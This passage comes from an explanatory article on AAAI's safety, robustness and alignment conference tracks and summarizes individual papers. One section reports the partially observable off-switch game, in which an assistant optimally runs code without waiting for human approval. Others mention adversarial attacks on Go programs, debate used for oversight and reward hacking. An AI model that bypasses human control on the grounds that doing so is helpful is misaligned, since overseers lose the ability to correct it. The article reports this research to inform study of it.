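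Overall accuracy did not fall significantly, but the experiment was not well suited to detecting a fall. The model was right about only 60% of the chosen reviews, compared with 87% of reviews in general. If people had become more suspicious of the model and agreed with it 10 percentage points less often, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would have dropped by only 2 points. With a model that was right 87% of the time, it would have dropped by more than 7 points. Reingold and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied a single task, with examples that were hard for the model.

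The other experiment used professionals doing their normal work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) asked three fraud analysts to review past purchases from an online retailer. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. The experiment had seven conditions with 500 purchases each, and two of those conditions used useless explanations. The main measure was the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

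| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and the model's fraud score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| The same, with a TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| The same, with a TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| The same, with a LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| The same, with randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
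| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

The score saved time, mostly because the analysts escalated fewer purchases, and each escalation counted as an extra ten minutes. None of the three real explanation methods significantly changed the revenue lost, and two significantly slowed the analysts down. The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

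A 2021 experiment by Sérgio Jesus and colleagues, with the same analysts and explanation methods, had found that explanations improved accuracy. But half of its purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality, and it counted every mistake equally, regardless of the purchase's value. Amarasinghe and colleagues corrected both problems and found no benefit from the explanations.

The study had only three analysts, though they were all the analysts the company had. They went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the time saved by the score. Practice can't account for the slowdown with explanations, because the explanations came later. The study tested only methods that explain a finished model by listing important features, so a model simple enough to understand directly might do better.

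### Traffic signals that people can read

In *π-Light*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) controlled traffic signals with a short program instead of a neural network. They designed a small programming language for the purpose and used an algorithm to search for the best program in it. The programs outperformed the methods they were compared with, worked in cities other than the one used for training, and could run on very limited hardware.

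The work by Gu and colleagues is robust in the 2023 sense, since a new city is an unfamiliar condition, but it is harder to call safe. They wanted signal policies that were readable, portable and needed little computing power, which is different from assurance that cars won't collide. A paper in the 2023 track, *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023), did aim at that assurance. It built road safety standards into the learning process and significantly reduced collisions in tests.

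Taken literally, the call for papers covers π-Light as responsible AI because it lists interpretability. But a readable program protects people only if someone reads it and can act on what they find, for example that a side street hardly ever gets a green light. π-Light is probably best described as robust, and as making safety and responsibility easier to check without establishing either. It could have entered the 2023 track on robustness alone. *SymLight* (2025) continued the search for signal policies that are both interpretable and practical to install.

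### One broad track or several narrow ones?

The main argument for a broad track is that the same system often has to be safe, fair and understandable at once, and that improving one property can damage another. For example, AAAI's table of contents lists a paper by Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco on a privacy technique that affects some groups more than others. If privacy and fairness had separate tracks, reviewers for each might have thought the paper belonged in the other. Methods can also carry over between topics. The lesson of the fraud experiment, that a tool should be tested on the real task with the people who will use it, also applies to a runtime monitor or a shield.

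One criticism of the track is that its papers have no common standard of success. Carr and colleagues could prove that a shield works if its map is accurate, while Reingold and colleagues had to infer the value of dissent from 178 people's guesses about hotel reviews. Fairness is even harder to assess because, as Leemann and colleagues point out, several of its formal definitions are incompatible. Reviewers were supposed to judge how well a paper's methods suited the demands of safety, robustness and responsibility, which is difficult when nobody has defined what responsibility requires. The lack of a clear definition also makes it hard to exclude papers. For example, one accepted paper was about labeling chest X-rays efficiently, and its title has no obvious link to safety, robustness or responsibility.

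The broader call doesn't seem to have crowded out the older subjects, since they had about as many papers as before. The complaint about the definition is more convincing, but it isn't really an argument for narrow tracks, because AAAI could have kept the broad track and defined "responsible".

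## Alignment in the 2025 track and its relation to the earlier two

AAAI did not run the SRRAI track in 2025, although people sometimes say it did. AAAI's general call, its list of organizers and the proceedings edited by Walsh and colleagues name only two special tracks, AI for Social Impact and AI Alignment.

The confusion may come from AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*. In a paragraph limiting each author to ten submissions, AAAI listed the two special tracks as "AISI and SRRAI" (AISI is AI for Social Impact). This was almost certainly a mistake, because AAAI told authors on the same page to select the AIA track when they submitted. A year later, AAAI (2025) reused the paragraph but changed the label to "AISI and AIA".

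### A new name or a new track?

The slip is also the best evidence that AIA was a renamed SRRAI. It suggests that whoever prepared the call adapted older text, or at first expected SRRAI to return. AIA appeared just as SRRAI disappeared, and both calls covered robustness and interpretability.

The alignment track (AIA) is better described as a new track that replaced SRRAI than as a continuation of it. AAAI wrote that it was "introducing" AIA, while it described AI for Social Impact as continuing from past years. It also appointed five new chairs and wrote new topics and keywords for AIA. When AAAI continued a track in 2024, it kept all the old topics and all three founding chairs.

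AAAI said it created AIA because, as AI systems become more capable, it becomes crucial that their goals and actions accord with human values. It doesn't seem to have explained why it dropped SRRAI.

### What the call covered

The alignment call listed eight topics, and about half had no real counterpart in the earlier calls.

| Topic | What AAAI wanted to know | In the earlier calls? |
|---|---|---|
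| Value alignment and reward modeling | How to model people's differing preferences and make AI systems follow them | No |
| Scalable oversight and control | How to supervise increasingly capable systems | Only the control part |
| Robustness and security | How to build systems that cope with new or hostile conditions, including deliberate misuse | Yes |
| Interpretability | How to explain models to different groups of people | Yes, from 2024 |
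| Governance | Which policies would spread the benefits and risks of AI fairly | No |
| Superintelligence | How to control systems that surpass humans in some respects | No |
| Evaluation | How to measure a model's safety and the effectiveness of alignment techniques | Partly |
| Participation | How to involve the people affected in choosing an AI system's values | No |

The 2023 track was mostly about keeping systems out of dangerous situations. For example, a shield can keep a robot away from a trap regardless of the robot's goal. Alignment is about what that goal is and who decides what it should be.

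Reviewers judged papers by four criteria:

- relevance to the problem of building safe and secure systems aligned with human values;
- engagement with earlier research on alignment;
- novelty of the method or analysis;
- quality of the evaluation.

These criteria are close to those for the AI for Social Impact track, which also included engagement with earlier work and quality of evaluation. The second criterion probably favored people already working on alignment over, for example, control engineers who had solved a related problem without calling it alignment.

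AAAI also didn't allow transfers between the main track and AIA, so authors had to choose one when they submitted. If reviewers thought a good paper wasn't about alignment, they couldn't move it to the main track.

### What the track accepted

The table groups the 66 papers listed in the AAAI (2025) table of contents based on their titles. As with the earlier tracks, the counts are approximate.

| Topic | Papers | Example |
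|---|---|---|
| Attacks, misuse and safeguards | 21 | A review of datasets for testing the safety of language models |
| Human preferences and values | 18 | Choosing better data for reward models |
| Explanation and interpretability | 6 | Whether methods for one kind of network work on another |
| Formal verification and guarantees | 5 | Checking image classifiers against blur-like changes |
| Oversight and incentives | 4 | Debate between AI models |
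| Fairness and bias | 3 | Social bias in code written by language models |
| Governance and society | 3 | A theory of AI personhood |
| Privacy | 2 | Training language models on private data |
| Other | 4 | Exam questions written with AI |

The biggest change from the earlier tracks is that safe reinforcement learning almost vanished. Together with planning and control, it had been one of the largest groups in both, but no 2025 title is clearly about it. Researchers in this area may have moved to the main track.

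Language models largely took its place. The next table counts titles that contain certain words. A title counts as naming LLMs only if it includes "LLM" or "large language model", in the singular or plural and with or without hyphens. This excludes two titles from 2023 that contain "language model" without "large". The counts come from the tables of contents published by AAAI (2023), AAAI (2024), AAAI (2025) and AAAI (2026).

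| Edition | Papers | Titles naming LLMs | Titles with a form of "align" | Titles with a form of "verify" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (SRAI) | 76 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2024 (SRRAI) | 109 | 7 (6%) | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 (AIA) | 66 | 17 (26%) | 19 | 3 |
| 2026 (AIA) | 106 | 40 (38%) | 40 | 0 |

The rule undercounts work on language models, since the title of the debate paper described below does not mention them. The track's new name probably also encouraged authors to put "alignment" in their titles.

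Some researchers published in both the old tracks and the new one. Lomuscio had three papers in 2023 and two in 2025, again about proving properties of neural networks. Abate and Xiaowei Huang had papers in all three editions. George Atia, who co-wrote the 2023 distinguished paper on worst-case rewards, returned with a paper on writing better prompts for language models.

Skalse and Abate followed their 2023 paper with *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*. The earlier paper assumed that a reward's value shrinks by the same factor with every step of delay, but people often don't discount like that. Someone may take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but prefer $11 in 31 days to $10 in 30. The 2025 paper is about how much an observer can learn about the preferences of such agents.

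#### A hard case: AI in the classroom

*LLMs in the Classroom*, by Gavin Witsken, Igor Crk and Eren Gultepe, is about how questions written with the help of AI worked out and how people perceived them. It is unclear whether this counts as alignment.

On a loose reading, the paper could count as alignment work, because a model that writes a plausible question testing the wrong skill has not done what the teacher wanted. AAAI also invited "human-centered approaches" to evaluation. But almost any study of whether an AI tool is useful would qualify on these grounds, including one of a spreadsheet assistant. AAAI's first criterion was stricter, since it required a problem central to developing safe and secure systems. By that standard the paper belongs in education research, and its acceptance suggests that reviewers applied the criterion generously.

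### When an assistant should bypass its off switch

A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, later a chair of the alignment track, and his colleagues studied this in a model called the off-switch game. In this game, an AI assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Both aim for what is best for the human, but only the human knows what that is. If the human is rational, the assistant has no reason to avoid shutdown.

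That result assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

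| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because it would be worth +2. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The gain comes entirely from users with version 1.0 and legacy code, who would have refused a run that was good for them. Garber and colleagues showed that this is the only optimal way to play.

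They also proved that if the human's information already includes everything useful in the assistant's, the assistant can always wait without loss. If the reverse is true, it never needs to wait. Garber and colleagues found that telling the human more, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less, although these proofs might suggest the opposite. A limited communication channel can also make it defer less, but full communication solves the problem. If the assistant in the example could say which code it had, the user could make every decision and average 2.

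The model assumes that asking carries no penalty, that the human is rational, that there is only one decision, and that the assistant shares the human's interests. The last assumption matters most for interpreting the result. This assistant bypasses the switch because doing so helps the user, which shows that avoiding shutdown is not proof of bad goals. This makes it harder to detect bad goals from shutdown avoidance, since a badly aligned assistant could also claim to be helping the user.

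### Superhuman but not robust

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem that would have fitted the 2023 track. Programs that play the board game Go are far better than any human, but earlier research had found that a specially trained opponent could beat them with a strategy human players easily counter. Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

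The first defense was to train KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, which its developer had already begun to do. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defense had taken, it won 92% of games against the defended program.

In the second defense, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker beat it in 90% of games, using 26% as much computing power as the defender's whole training. Giving the defender much more time for each move reduced the attacker's win rate to 42%, so the defense gave partial protection.

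For the third defense, the researchers replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, to test whether the network's design caused the weakness. The new program played at a professional level but had the same weakness. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself.

Go should be an easy case for robustness because the programs are extremely strong, an attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well does not conflict with resisting attack. Tseng and colleagues concluded that robustness will be hard to achieve elsewhere too. This is a strong argument against the idea that more capable systems will automatically be robust. It is weaker as a forecast for deployed products, because the attackers could query the program as often as they liked and the program always had to make a move, whereas a company can restrict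 access or have people check important decisions.

### Using debate to supervise a stronger model

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) combines two approaches to supervising systems with more knowledge than their human supervisors. Scalable oversight is meant to improve the supervisor, while weak-to-strong generalization is meant to help a strong model learn correctly from a weak supervisor's imperfect labels.

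They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system:

1. Copies of the large model argue for opposing answers to a question.
2. The small model trains on correct answers, with the debate as extra context.
3. The small model labels new questions, and the large model trains on those labels.

The debates helped the small model extract reliable information from a large model it couldn't simply trust. Combining several small models made the labels more robust, partly because a single small model struggled to use long arguments. The whole procedure improved the large model's results on a standard set of language tasks. However, these tasks have known answers, and the hardest problems for human supervisors are those with no answer to look up.

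Later experiments give a better idea of when debate works. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used one model to judge another's answers during training. The experimenters weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts were more reliable when an opponent could reply to the first debater, and more reliable still when the first debater could then respond. With the normal judge, preliminary tests found no benefit from the first debater's response.

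*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate improved on simpler methods when the judge was above a certain level of ability. So debate may be most useful to judges that are weak but still above that level. It is unclear whether the level rises as the debaters improve. If it does, that would be a problem for human judges.

### Who gets powerful AI, and when?

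*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) would have had no obvious place in either earlier call, because it offers a simple economic model with consequences for policy rather than a new algorithm or experiment.

A developer spends $i$ dollars on computing power to train a model. Hardware prices determine how many operations this buys, $f_h(i)$, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well the trained model performs:

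$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computing power needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these imply that training costs fell by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which would reduce the cost of a $1,000 training run to about $6 over four years. The actual cost of training one standard image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

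Suppose one company spends $100 million on a model and another spends $1 million. At the same rate, the smaller company could match the larger one's first model after a little over three and a half years. By then, $100 million would buy what once cost $10 billion.

If dangerous abilities require high performance, the largest developers will usually discover them first, and others will get them later. Pilz and colleagues concluded that governments should oversee the largest users of computing power and use the time before others catch up to prepare defenses. They warned that this works only for a time and may fail where attack is much easier than defense, as it could be in biology.

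The delay is the weak point. The model gives a reason to expect one but doesn't predict how long it will last. The delay disappears if a leading developer publishes its AI model's parameters, and it shrinks if performance stops improving. It could also grow, because the biggest developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best algorithms secret.

### Awards and later editions

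AAAI gave no award to a paper from the alignment track in 2025. According to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2025 outstanding paper award winners* (2025), three papers won the general award, and a fourth, on biased collections of wildlife photographs, won the award for the AI for Social Impact track. AAAI's own list puts the fourth paper under "AI for Social Alignment Track", which mixes the two tracks' names and could mislead someone looking for an alignment winner.

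*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, by Yang Liu, Masahiro Kaneko and Chenhui Chu, won AIA's best paper award in 2026. That year's edition, in Singapore, had the same eight topics and four criteria as the first. Hadfield-Menell and Sanneman remained chairs, joined by Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University. The track grew from 66 papers to 106. All three researchers who wrote the debate paper returned. So did Tseng and his colleague Adam Gleave, with work on attacks against language models' safeguards. Lennart Heim also returned, with a paper on reporting harm from AI.

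For the 2027 conference in Montréal, AAAI (2026) rewrote the call. Hadfield-Menell is still a chair, now with Mitchell Gordon, also of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The call lists ten topics instead of eight and 22 keywords instead of 12. The topic "Superintelligence" became "Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research", which includes overseeing AI systems that do safety research. The two additional topics are interaction between people and AI, including manipulation and emotional reliance, and the combined effects of many AI systems on society. The evaluation topic now includes what happens to a test when a model recognizes that it is being tested. AAAI also added a fifth criterion that favors datasets, measurements and tools that others can use.

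AIA also became more separate from the rest of the conference. Its papers were due on August 21, 2026, more than three weeks after those for the main track, and its timetable has no date for early rejections. AAAI still did not allow transfers, but it told authors who had submitted to the main track that they could withdraw and resubmit to AIA.

SRRAI did not return in AAAI's general call for 2027, which again listed only AI for Social Impact and AI Alignment as special tracks. The description of the alignment track includes formal safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use and are close to the assurance that AAAI wanted in 2023. AAAI (2026) lists Balaraman Ravindran, one of the 2024 track's chairs, as a program co-chair of the whole conference.
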